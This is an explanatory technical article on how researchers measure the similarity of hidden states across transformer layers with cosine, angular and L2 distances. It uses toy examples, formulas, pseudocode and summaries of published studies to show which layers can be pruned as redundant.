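# Measuring how similar the layers of a transformer language model are, and what this says about redundant depth

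## What does it mean for a layer of a language model to be redundant?

A transformer language model predicts the next piece of a text by passing vectors through a stack of layers, which share one design but have different learned weights. The stack usually has 12 to 96 layers or more (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Loosely speaking, a layer is redundant if the model would work about as well without it. Researchers look for such layers by comparing the vectors that enter a layer with those that leave it, on the assumption that a layer matters little if it barely changes the vectors.

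Finding redundant layers is useful because deleting a layer removes both its weights and its arithmetic, so memory use and computation fall in proportion to the number of layers cut, as *QTALE* (2026), a paper on skipping layers at run time, points out. Redundancy also matters scientifically. A transformer can build one result on another only by going from layer to layer, so depth limits how many steps a computation can have. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ask whether deeper models use the extra layers to compose higher-order computations or just spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that if a model still works well without many of its deep layers, then either pretraining makes poor use of the weights there or the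 shallow layers hold most of the knowledge.

### From token to prediction

Most of this work concerns decoder-only models, in which the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model starts each position from its token's row in an embedding matrix, which has one row of *d* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In the simplest scheme, it then adds a second vector that encodes the position in the sequence; other models encode position during attention. The original 2017 transformer had *d* = 512, and large current models use several thousand.

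A token's hidden state is the vector that represents it at a given depth. Every layer takes in a hidden state of *d* numbers for each token and returns one of the same size, so an engineer can stack layers, or remove one and connect the layers on either side of it.

Inside a layer, attention comes first. It is the only step that moves information between tokens. An attention head (one of several that run in parallel) multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. For token *i*, the head then computes a weighted sum of the values of all tokens up to *i*:

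$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. In "The chicken did not cross the road because it was too tired", a head can use these weights to bring information from "chicken" into the vector for "it". A last matrix maps the combined output of the heads back to *d* numbers.

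The feed-forward step, or MLP, then works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that makes it longer (2,048 numbers in the original model), applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return it to length *d*.

Before each of these two steps the model normalises the vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean μ of the vector's own *d* numbers, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned gain γ and offset β:

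$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Many current models use RMSNorm, a variant that skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root mean square of the numbers (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). With either method, attention and the MLP receive a vector of roughly standard length, however long the hidden state has become. The hidden state itself is not rescaled, because only the copy passed to attention or the MLP is normalised. This design is called pre-norm. The 2017 transformer was post-norm, meaning it normalised the sum after adding each step's output.

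Writing $x^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden state that enters layer ℓ, and leaving the other tokens out of the notation, a pre-norm layer computes

$$a = \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(x^{(\ell)})), \qquad m = \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(x^{(\ell)} + a)), \qquad x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + a + m$$

After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

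### A sum of updates

Attention and MLP together make up one function $f_\ell$, and the whole stack then follows a single rule:

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + f_\ell(x^{(\ell)})$$

The added vector $f_\ell(x^{(\ell)})$ is the layer's update, and it equals the layer's output minus its input. Applying the rule from the first layer to the last gives

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f_\ell(x^{(\ell)})$$

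so the final hidden state is the embedding plus every update, each with a weight of one. The running total is the residual stream, a view that Jurafsky and Martin credit to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The sum even extends to the prediction. The unembedding is a linear map, so Ferrando and colleagues can split each token's score into a contribution from the embedding, one from each attention head and one from each MLP, provided they treat the scale of the final normalisation as a constant.

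Gromov and colleagues reason that if this sum had many independent terms, deleting a few layers would hardly matter. But the terms depend on one another, since each layer's output is the next layer's input, so they also require that the hidden state change slowly with depth. If a layer's output nearly equals its input, the next layer receives almost the same vector whether or not that layer is there. For a run of *n* layers to be removable, the vector entering the run should nearly equal the vector leaving it.

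Deleting a layer amounts to setting its update to zero, as *TELL-TALE* (2025) formulates it, so that the layer passes its input on untouched. But the damage does not stop at one missing term. If layer ℓ−1 goes, layer ℓ has to work on the older vector:

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell-1)} + f_\ell(x^{(\ell-1)})$$

When an earlier layer is deleted, the update from layer ℓ changes, which alters the input of layer ℓ+1, and so on to the top. The change also spreads between tokens, because each token attends to earlier tokens whose vectors have changed too. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, notes that writing the hidden state as a sum does not guarantee what happens when one term changes, because the later terms respond non-linearly. A small disturbance may fade or grow on its way up. Gromov and colleagues predict from this that deleting a shallow layer should do more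 harm than deleting a deep one, since more layers come after it.

Not all models use the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that widen the residual stream and multiply it by a learned mixing matrix at each step before adding the update. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes attention residuals, which replace the equal weights with learned ones, so that a layer's input is a weighted average of earlier outputs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a model that applies such weights to groups of four layers and uses the plain sum within each group. In these designs a layer's input may differ a good deal from the previous layer's output, so comparing the outputs of consecutive layers no longer isolates what one layer did.

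### Three meanings of "redundant"

The word covers three properties that a layer can have separately.

A layer may be redundant because it is a *near-identity*, meaning that its output hardly differs from its input. *Skip-It?* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, calls this geometric redundancy and defines it as an average distance below some threshold ε between the layer's input and output hidden states. The distance is often based on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To measure it, researchers run a sample of text (the calibration set) through the model and collect the hidden states, without needing the model's predictions.

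A layer may be *dispensable*, meaning that the model loses little without it. Here the researcher has to delete the layer and choose a measure of loss. Perplexity scores the model against real text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $t_i$ are the tokens that actually occur. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to guessing evenly among ten tokens, and lower is better. KL divergence compares the altered model with the original and needs no correct answer. If *p* holds the original probabilities for the next token and *q* the altered ones, it is

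$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

which is zero when the two agree exactly. The measures can disagree. A model that shifts probability from one wrong token to another has a KL divergence above zero and an unchanged perplexity.

After pruning a trained model by deleting some of its layers, researchers often fine-tune it briefly on ordinary text, which Gromov and colleagues call healing. With healing, a layer counts as dispensable if the remaining layers can take over its work after a little more training. A layer that can be removed only with healing was therefore contributing something to the original model.

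Finally, two layers may be *duplicates*, meaning that they produce the same update when given the same input. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) tests for this by replacement, copying one layer's weights into the other's slot and measuring the KL divergence from the original model. It distinguishes this from interchange, in which the two layers trade places and both still run, which tests whether their order matters. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) swaps neighbouring layers in this way, running layer ℓ+1 before layer ℓ.

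We can distinguish these properties with a toy model that has three numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of two words, "yes" and "no". Suppose a token's hidden state starts at (100, −1, 0). Whatever their input, layers A and B each add (0, 1, 0) and layer C adds (0, 0, 100), so the final state is (100, 1, 100). The read-out applies RMSNorm without a learned gain, then scores "yes" at 200 times the second number of the result and "no" at −200 times it. The full model gives "yes" a probability of 99.3%.

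| Layer | Angle between its input and output | Probability of "yes" after deleting it | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.6° | 50% | 0.65 |
| C | 45° | 99.9% | 0.009 |

Layers A and B are near-identities and duplicates of each other, yet removing either one leaves the second number at zero and makes the prediction a coin toss. Layer C turns the hidden state by 45 degrees but can be removed, because the read-out ignores the third number except through the normalisation. Layers can also produce similar hidden states without being duplicates. A layer that subtracted 1 in B's place would turn the vector by the same 0.6 degrees but do the opposite of what B does. Swapping A and C does not change the output, even though they compute different functions and copying C into A's slot makes the prediction a coin toss again.

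Hartman and colleagues prove that geometric redundancy carries over to the task under an extra assumption. Roughly, the best possible prediction from the hidden states must change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in those states. Their bound on the error grows with the square of that multiple. A read-out that multiplies one small coordinate by 200 makes the multiple large and the guarantee weak.

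The toy layers also show that whether a layer is dispensable depends on the text. If the token starts from (100, 5, 0), the model answers "yes" with near certainty with or without layer A. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues more generally that redundancy is a property of a model, a calibration set and an objective together, and that changing the calibration set or the objective can change which layers are safe to remove.

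## How are cosine and L2 distances between layers calculated?

Researchers mainly use cosine or L2 distance to measure how much a layer changes its input. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the input and output vectors, so it ignores their lengths. L2 distance is the length of the difference between the two vectors, so it doesn't distinguish a change in direction from a change in length. Papers also differ in which tokens and depths they compare and how they average the results, so two papers can report different numbers for the same model.

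### Measures for a single token

Take one token, and let *x* be its hidden state before a layer (or a run of layers) and *y* its hidden state afterwards. The dot product *x · y* multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the length ‖x‖ is the square root of *x · x*. Cosine similarity is

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}$$

It equals 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, turned it into a score for each layer, which they named Block Influence (BI):

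$$\text{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{m,t}\left[\cos\left(x^{(\ell)}_{m,t},\, x^{(\ell+1)}_{m,t}\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{m,t}$ is the average over all texts *m* and tokens *t*. A layer that never changes a vector's direction has a BI of 0, and one that turned every vector by a right angle would have a BI of 1. Gromov and colleagues use the angle itself, divided by π so that it runs from 0 to 1:

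$$d_{\text{ang}}(x, y) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left(\frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}\right)$$

L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two vectors, and dividing by the input's length gives a relative version:

$$d_{L2}(x, y) = \|y - x\|, \qquad d_{\text{rel}}(x, y) = \frac{\|y - x\|}{\|x\|}$$

Across a single layer, the L2 distance is the length of the update.

Suppose a layer receives (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and adds (0, 0, 1). The output is (3, 4, 1), which has length √26, or about 5.099. The dot product of input and output is 9 + 16 + 0 = 25, so the cosine is 25 / (5 × 5.099) = 0.981, and 1 minus the cosine is 0.019. The angle is 11.3 degrees, which gives an angular distance of 0.063. The first row of the table shows these values. The second row uses the same input with an update of (3, 4, 0), and the third uses the original update with an input ten times as long.

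| Input | Update | Cosine | BI | Angular distance | L2 distance | Relative L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.981 | 0.019 | 0.063 | 1 | 0.2 |
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| (30, 40, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.02 |

In the second row the layer doubles the vector, but cosine, BI and angular distance are the same as if the layer had done nothing, because they depend only on the angle. Rescaling still matters in a pre-norm model. The next layer normalises its input, so it computes the same update from (6, 8, 0) as from (3, 4, 0), but that update turns the longer vector less. If the update is (0, 0, 1), it turns (3, 4, 0) by 11.3 degrees and (6, 8, 0) by only 5.7. A layer that only lengthened vectors would therefore weaken the effect of every later layer.

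Plain L2 distance has the opposite fault. It is 1 in both the first and third rows, although the update is a fifth of the input's length in one and a fiftieth in the other. Hidden states tend to grow longer with depth in pre-norm models, so the same L2 distance is a smaller relative change in a deep layer than in a shallow one. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) chose cosine similarity for this reason in *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*. They argue that the growth biases measures that depend on length, since dot products are higher in deep layers and L2 distances are smaller in early ones.

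Dividing by a length removes most of this bias while still registering a change of scale. The relative L2 distance above divides by the input. Men and colleagues also test Relative Magnitude, a measure from earlier work that divides the update by the output. If both are computed from vector lengths, they are close in the first row (0.2 and 0.196) but differ for the doubling in the second row (1 and 0.5).

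### How L2 distance and cosine are related

The two kinds of measure are linked by a short identity. Writing the squared L2 distance as a dot product and multiplying it out gives

$$\|y - x\|^2 = (y - x) \cdot (y - x) = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\, x \cdot y$$

By the definition of cosine similarity, $x \cdot y = \|x\| \|y\| \cos(x, y)$. Substituting this gives the law of cosines from school geometry:

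$$\|y - x\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\|x\|\|y\|\cos(x, y)$$

Adding and subtracting $2\|x\|\|y\|$ then splits the squared distance into two parts:

$$\|y - x\|^2 = (\|y\| - \|x\|)^2 + 2\|x\|\|y\|\,(1 - \cos(x, y))$$

The first part comes from the change in length and the second from the change in direction. In the first row of the table, the parts are 0.01 and 0.99, so the update was nearly all a change in direction. In the second row, they are 25 and 0.

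If a layer leaves the vector's length unchanged, the relative L2 distance between its input and output is exactly $\sqrt{2(1 - \cos)}$. The update can therefore be sizable even when the cosine is close to 1. At a cosine of 0.98, it is a fifth as long as the input. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) labels some layers "idle" because the similarity between adjacent layers exceeds 95%. But turning a vector by an angle θ requires an update at least sin θ times as long as the vector, which is 31% of the input's length at a cosine of exactly 0.95.

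For small angles, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so BI shrinks much faster than the update. Halving the update in the first row to (0, 0, 0.5) halves the angular distance to 0.032 but cuts BI to a quarter, about 0.005. A plot of BI therefore shows more contrast between layers than a plot of angles.

### Combining angle and length

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of information in *SimDiff*. For each layer, they compute one minus the cosine and one of two difference measures. MSSD is the squared L2 distance averaged over tokens, and MASD is the average absolute change per coordinate. In the first row of the table, MSSD would be 1 and MASD 1/3. In the second, they would be 25 and 7/3. Squaring makes MSSD sensitive to a few large changes, which they take as a sign of an important layer, while MASD reflects the layer's routine contribution.

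The importance score is a weighted average of the two kinds of evidence:

$$I = \alpha \,\sigma(\text{difference}) + (1 - \alpha)\,\frac{1 - \cos}{2}$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight α comes from a search that prunes the model at two trial values, measures perplexity on 100 samples and discards the third of the interval next to the worse value. The score therefore depends on trial deletions as well as on hidden states. The sigmoid of 25 differs from 1 by only about one part in a hundred billion, so layers with large MSSD values all get practically the same difference score, even when those values differ widely.

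Whether length carries useful information seems to depend on the model. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) uses the movement of hidden states, between layers and over time, to predict whether a model's answer is correct. Replacing L2 distance with cosine similarity made the score much weaker on the Qwen3 reasoning models, and the variant that compared states over time often did worse than chance. But on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine versions could match or beat the original. These results are about predicting correct answers, so they don't settle which measure is better at finding layers to delete.

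### From single tokens to a similarity map

To extend the measurement from one token to a whole model, a researcher first chooses a calibration set of text, which needs no labels. Gromov and colleagues suggest neutral pretraining text for a general result, or samples from a specific task if the model will later be fine-tuned for it. Common sources are C4 (cleaned web pages), WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles), PG19 (books) and SlimPajama (a mixture of sources).

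Next, the researcher runs each text through the unmodified model and records hidden states at fixed points, usually with a forward hook, a function the software calls whenever a given layer runs. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, record the input to every layer. Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026), in *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models through Domain-Aware Layer Selection*, record both the input and the output of each layer. The inputs and outputs largely coincide, because a model with *N* layers has only *N* + 1 distinct states per token, the embedding and the output of each layer.

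The comparison always pairs a token with itself at two depths, never with another token. For depths *i* and *j*, Yun and colleagues scale each hidden state to length 1, take the dot product, and average over all tokens in all texts:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sum_m K_m} \sum_{m} \sum_{t=1}^{K_m} \cos\left(x^{(i)}_{m,t},\, x^{(j)}_{m,t}\right)$$

where text *m* has $K_m$ tokens. Filling in $S_{ij}$ for every pair of depths gives the similarity map. It is symmetric, its diagonal is all ones, and the BI of layer ℓ is one minus the cell just off the diagonal, $S_{\ell,\ell+1}$.

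Storing every hidden state first would take a lot of space. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so 128 texts of 2,048 tokens produce about 71 GB in 16-bit precision. One text produces only about 0.55 GB, and the program can delete it as soon as it has updated the running sums:

```
cos_sum, l2_sum = zeros(N+1, N+1), zeros(N+1, N+1)
count = 0

for text in calibration_set:
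    H = record_hidden_states(model, text)   # depths × tokens × d
    H = convert_to_64_bit(H)
    for t in positions(text):
        G  = H[:, t] @ transpose(H[:, t])   # dot products, all pairs of depths
        sq = diagonal(G)                    # squared lengths
        for every pair of depths (i, j):
            cos_sum[i, j] += G[i, j] / sqrt(sq[i] * sq[j])
            l2_sum[i, j]  += sqrt(max(sq[i] + sq[j] - 2*G[i, j], 0))
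        count += 1
    delete H

cos_map = cos_sum / count
l2_map  = l2_sum / count
BI[l]   = 1 - cos_map[l, l+1]               # for each layer l
```

The line for L2 distance uses the identity derived above, so both maps can be computed from a single table of dot products. In practice, programmers replace the inner loops with one matrix operation. The conversion to 64-bit numbers matters because the identity subtracts large, nearly equal quantities. If two vectors have squared lengths near 10,000 and are a squared distance of 1 apart, 16-bit arithmetic loses the distance, since 16-bit numbers of that size are at least 8 apart.

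### Choices that vary between papers

Most of these papers average over every token. Gromov and colleagues use only the final token of each text, because its hidden state is the only one that depends on the whole sequence. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) uses the same measure for models that take speech as input, with data from the task itself. The last token suits a question-answering prompt, since the model produces its answer from that position, but it is an arbitrary token in a web page cut off at a fixed length. Using it also gives only one comparison per text, whereas averaging over all tokens gives 2,048 for a 2,048-token text, though these are not independent samples because neighbouring tokens share most of their context.

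**Adjacent layers or blocks.** BI compares states one layer apart. Gromov and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues in their work on streamlining, compare states *n* layers apart and look for the block with the smallest change:

$$\ell^*(n) = \arg\min_\ell \, d_{\text{ang}}\left(x^{(\ell)}, x^{(\ell+n)}\right)$$

(Chen and colleagues maximise the cosine instead.) This is a stricter test, because small changes can add up. If eight layers each turned a vector by 11.3 degrees in the same plane and direction, each would have a BI of 0.019, but together they would turn it by about 90 degrees. If the turns alternated in direction, the vector would end where it began. The angular distance across a block cannot exceed the sum of the angular distances across its layers, but BI has no such limit, because two 45-degree turns in the same direction score 0.29 each and 1 together.

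The meaning of *n* also varies between papers. Gromov and colleagues compare $x^{(\ell)}$ with $x^{(\ell+n)}$ and delete *n* layers. The speech paper also compares states *n* layers apart, but it keeps the first layer of the block and deletes the other *n* − 1.

Papers differ in how they average over tokens. Yun and colleagues pool the tokens from all texts, so longer texts count for more. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) averages within each text first and then over texts, as Chen and colleagues do in the streamlining paper. The two methods agree when all texts have the same length. For one text of 10 tokens with an average cosine of 0.80 and another of 990 tokens with an average of 0.98, pooling gives 0.978 and averaging by text gives 0.89.

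Cosine and angular distance always rank pairs of vectors by closeness in the same order, and Gromov and colleagues do not expect the choice between them to matter much. Averages over several texts can disagree, though. Suppose one layer has a cosine of 0.95 on each of two texts, while another has 1 on the first and 0.9 on the second. Both layers have an average cosine of 0.95, but their average angular distances are 0.101 and 0.072.

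Larger errors come from combining vectors before comparing them. One shortcut is to flatten each layer's whole matrix of hidden states into a single long vector and take one cosine. (The *SimDiff* paper also mentions flattening, but only to list the tokens of all texts in one row, after which it compares them one by one.) The cosine of two fully flattened matrices is

$$\frac{\sum_t x_t \cdot y_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \|x_t\|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t \|y_t\|^2}}$$

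so tokens with long vectors dominate. Take one token of length 100 that a layer leaves alone and nine tokens of length 1 that it turns by 60 degrees. The average cosine is 0.55, but the flattened cosine is 0.9996.

Mean pooling, which averages a text's token vectors before taking the cosine, hides changes to individual tokens that cancel out. If a layer moves one token from (10, 0) to (10, 5) and another from (10, 0) to (10, −5), the cosine between each token's old and new vectors is 0.894, but the average is (10, 0) both before and after, which gives a cosine of 1. Khaki and colleagues store mean-pooled vectors because the vectors take little space and several of their baselines can reuse them, but they define their own similarity score token by token.

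Pooling also makes the result depend on the length of the text. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each hidden state as a direction μ shared by all tokens at that layer, plus random noise. Averaging *k* tokens keeps μ and shrinks the noise by a factor of √*k*. Under this model, two unrelated texts of *k* tokens each have a cosine of roughly 1 / (1 + *c*/*k*), where *c* is the squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of μ. If *c* is 1, the cosine is about 0.5 for single tokens and about 0.99 for texts of 100 tokens.

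Some software, including the Hugging Face library for Llama and many other models, returns the last hidden state only after the final normalisation. Comparing this vector with the input to the last layer mixes the layer's effect with that of the normalisation.

Suppose the last layer produces the (3, 4, 1) of the first example. RMSNorm without a learned gain rescales it to about (1.02, 1.36, 0.34). The cosine with the input is still 0.981, but the L2 distance rises from 1 to 3.3. Learned gains also change the vector's direction. With gains of 1, 1 and 5, it points along (3, 4, 5), and the cosine falls to 0.71. Yun and colleagues avoid the effects of this normalisation by recording only the inputs to layers, but their maps therefore cannot show what the last layer does. A hook on that layer can record its output before the normalisation.

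Published heat maps may also have been rescaled for display. In their heat maps, Gromov and colleagues give each block size its own row and rescale each row to run from 0 to 1. The colours show which block of a given size changes least, but not whether that change is small, and they can't be compared between rows. Khaki and colleagues standardise their scores across layers by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which also keeps the ranking but removes the absolute level.

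### How much text the measurement needs

The typical set-ups differ by more than a factor of ten in the number of texts:

| Work | Text | Tokens | States compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov and colleagues | 10,000 samples from C4 | Last | *n* layers apart |
| Men and colleagues | Samples from PG19 | All | Adjacent |
| Chen and colleagues, streamlining | 500 samples from SlimPajama | All | *n* layers apart |
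| Yun and colleagues | 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens from C4 | All | Every pair |
| Chen and colleagues, *SimDiff* | 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens from WikiText-2 | All | Adjacent |
| Khaki and colleagues | 9,000 passes on images with prompts | All | Adjacent |

The smaller sets seem to be enough for choosing layers. Yun and colleagues varied the number of sequences from 32 to 512 and their length from 512 to 2,048 tokens, and switched from C4 to WikiText-2. Their method picked the same seven layers every time, on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Chen and colleagues found that cosine similarity chose the same eight layers of Llama2-7B on SlimPajama, WikiText and C4. The similarity values may still vary when the choice of layers doesn't, and Yun and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over to very different text.

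### The cost in forward passes

The main practical reason to measure similarity is that it takes little compute. One forward pass (one run of a text through the model) produces the hidden states at all depths. Hinostroza and colleagues count *T* forward passes for a calibration set of *T* texts, however many layers the model has. Deleting each of the *N* layers in turn and measuring accuracy takes *N* × *T* passes, and methods that compare the pruned model's output with the original's take (*N* + 1) × *T*. With 32 layers and 128 texts, similarity takes 128 passes and deletion takes 4,096. In their timings, similarity took minutes and deletion took hours.

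The comparisons add almost no computation to the forward pass. For Llama-3.1-8B, the dot products between all pairs of depths take roughly 4 million multiplications per token, against about 8 billion for the forward pass. Deleting a layer doesn't change the hidden states before it, so a program that deletes layers one at a time can keep the hidden states from the original run and restart from the deleted layer. This saves about half of the computation on average.

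Similarity scores save even more passes compared with trial deletion when a researcher wants to remove several layers. A model with 32 layers has 528 blocks of consecutive layers, counting single layers and the whole stack. Testing each block by deletion on 128 texts would take 67,584 passes, while one similarity map covering all of them would take 128. Hinostroza and colleagues instead remove one layer at a time and recompute the scores after each removal. Removing 8 of 32 layers this way on 128 texts takes 228 trial deletions, or 29,184 passes, compared with 1,024 passes using cosine similarity.

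## Which depth ranges look alike in real models?

In most models that researchers have studied, a long run of layers in the middle or upper part of the stack produces similar hidden states, while the first and last layers produce hidden states unlike these. The position of the run and the distance over which the similarity lasts depend on the model family.

### How to read a similarity map

Most similarity maps are square heat maps with depth on both axes and brighter colours for higher cosines. The table below gives the values for such a map of an invented five-layer model whose hidden states all lie in one plane. The embedding (depth 0) is at 0 degrees, and the states after the five layers are at 50, 60, 65, 70 and 110 degrees. Each cell is the cosine of the angle between two of these states.

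| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| **1** | 0.64 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| **2** | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| **3** | 0.42 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| **4** | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.77 |
| **5** | −0.34 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1 |

The cells next to the diagonal give the cosine similarity across a single layer. They are 0.64, 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.77, so layers 1 and 5 change the vector's direction most.

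Depths 1 to 4 form a bright square block in which every cosine is at least 0.94. A block is a stronger pattern than a bright line beside the diagonal, because the state at the start of the block still resembles the state at its end. A block of four depths covers only three layers, here layers 2, 3 and 4.

The first and last rows are darker. One large change is enough to darken an edge row. For example, layer 1 rotates the vector by 50 degrees, and every comparison between the embedding and a later layer includes that rotation.

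The rate at which the colour fades away from the diagonal shows how successive layers' turns combine. Averaging the cells that are one layer apart, then two layers apart, and so on gives 0.88, 0.79, 0.67, 0.42 and −0.34. For comparison, suppose every layer turned the vector in a new direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones. The cosine across a run of layers would then be the product of the individual layers' cosines. Two layers at 0.90 each would give 0.81, as would about eleven layers at 0.98. If the colour fades faster than this, successive layers are turning the vector the same way. In the toy model, the cosines of layers 2 to 4 multiply to 0.98, but the cosine across all three is 0.94. If the colour fades more slowly, later layers are partly undoing earlier turns.

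### Similar deep layers and a distinct last layer

Gromov and colleagues mapped seven open models with 32 to 80 layers: Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, first-generation Qwen with 7 and 14 billion, Mistral-7B, and Phi-2 with 2.7 billion. In their heat maps, unlike the table above, the horizontal axis gives a block's starting layer and the vertical axis gives its number of layers, *n*. Each row therefore contains one diagonal of an ordinary similarity map, and blocks that include the final layer lie along the slanting outer edge. Yellow marks a small angular distance and purple a large one.

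In most of the seven models, the smallest distances are between deep layers, so a block of deep layers usually changes the vector's direction less than a block of the same size earlier in the model. Blocks that include the final layer are the exception, and in most models their distances are at or near the maximum for their size.

The details vary by model. In Phi-2, and for the largest blocks in Llama-2-7B, the last few layers, not just the final one, are unlike the rest. Both Qwen models have what Gromov and colleagues call odd "islands" of high similarity among shallow blocks, which the other model families lack.

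The researchers rescaled each row separately, so readers cannot compare colours between rows. In the toy model, the single layers turn the vector by 50, 10, 5, 5 and 40 degrees, which rescale to 1, 0.11, 0, 0 and 0.78. The two four-layer blocks turn it by 70 and 60 degrees, which rescale to 1 and 0. The 60-degree turn gets the same deep yellow as the 5-degree turns because it is the smaller of the two in its row. The maps therefore cannot show whether similarity lasts over longer distances. Gromov and colleagues also plot the distances for Llama-2-70B without rescaling, and in that plot the curve for single layers is lowest and the curve for 64-layer blocks is highest.

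*Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) had already found that the last layer is distinct. It compared the layers of BERT and XLNet, two earlier transformers, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same tokens relative to one another. Neighbouring layers were generally very similar, but the final pair, layers 11 and 12, were much less so. Since the same pattern appears with a different measure and older designs, it is unlikely to be a quirk of angular distance. The size of the drop is harder to judge, because a similarity map may also include the effect of the final normalisation.

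*Deja Vu* (2023) plotted the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output in the OPT models. It was close to 1 in the later layers, where the input had a much larger norm than the update. It was low in the first layer because the update was large compared with the input.

### Which layers change the vector least

Some studies give layer numbers as well as heat maps. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, from September 2026, divides a model into layers that turn text into abstract representations, layers that reason, and layers that turn the result back into text. It labels a run of reasoning layers "idle" if the cosine similarity between adjacent layers stays high.

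The measurement uses the last token of each prompt. The paper describes the idle layers as having similarities above 95%, but it uses a threshold of 0.94, set just below the plateau of about 0.95 in its plots. The prompts come from four datasets. ProofWriter and FOLIO test formal logic, LogicalDeduction involves working out the order of a set of objects, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

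Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, numbered from 0. Layers 20 to 29 were idle on ProofWriter and FOLIO, and layers 22 to 29 on the other two datasets. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, only layers 24 and 25 were idle, and only on LogicalDeduction.

In *StructLens*, Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) ranked layers by Block Influence, using all tokens in ten Wikipedia samples. Layers 24 to 27 had the four lowest scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and layers 15 to 17 had the three lowest in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

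| Model | Layers in model | Criterion | Layers that change least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | Adjacent cosine above 0.94, last token | 20–29 or 22–29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | Four lowest BI scores, all tokens | 24–27 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 28 | Adjacent cosine above 0.94, last token | 24–25 on one dataset, none on three |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | Three lowest BI scores, all tokens | 15–17 |

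The results for the two Llama models agree well, although the studies used different tokens and different text. The flattest stretch in both begins about two thirds of the way up or a little later and ends before the last layers, which is consistent with the maps of Llama-2. In Qwen2.5 the flattest layers are just past the middle. The two Qwen rows disagree, and we can't tell from the table whether this is due to the model version, the choice of tokens or the text.

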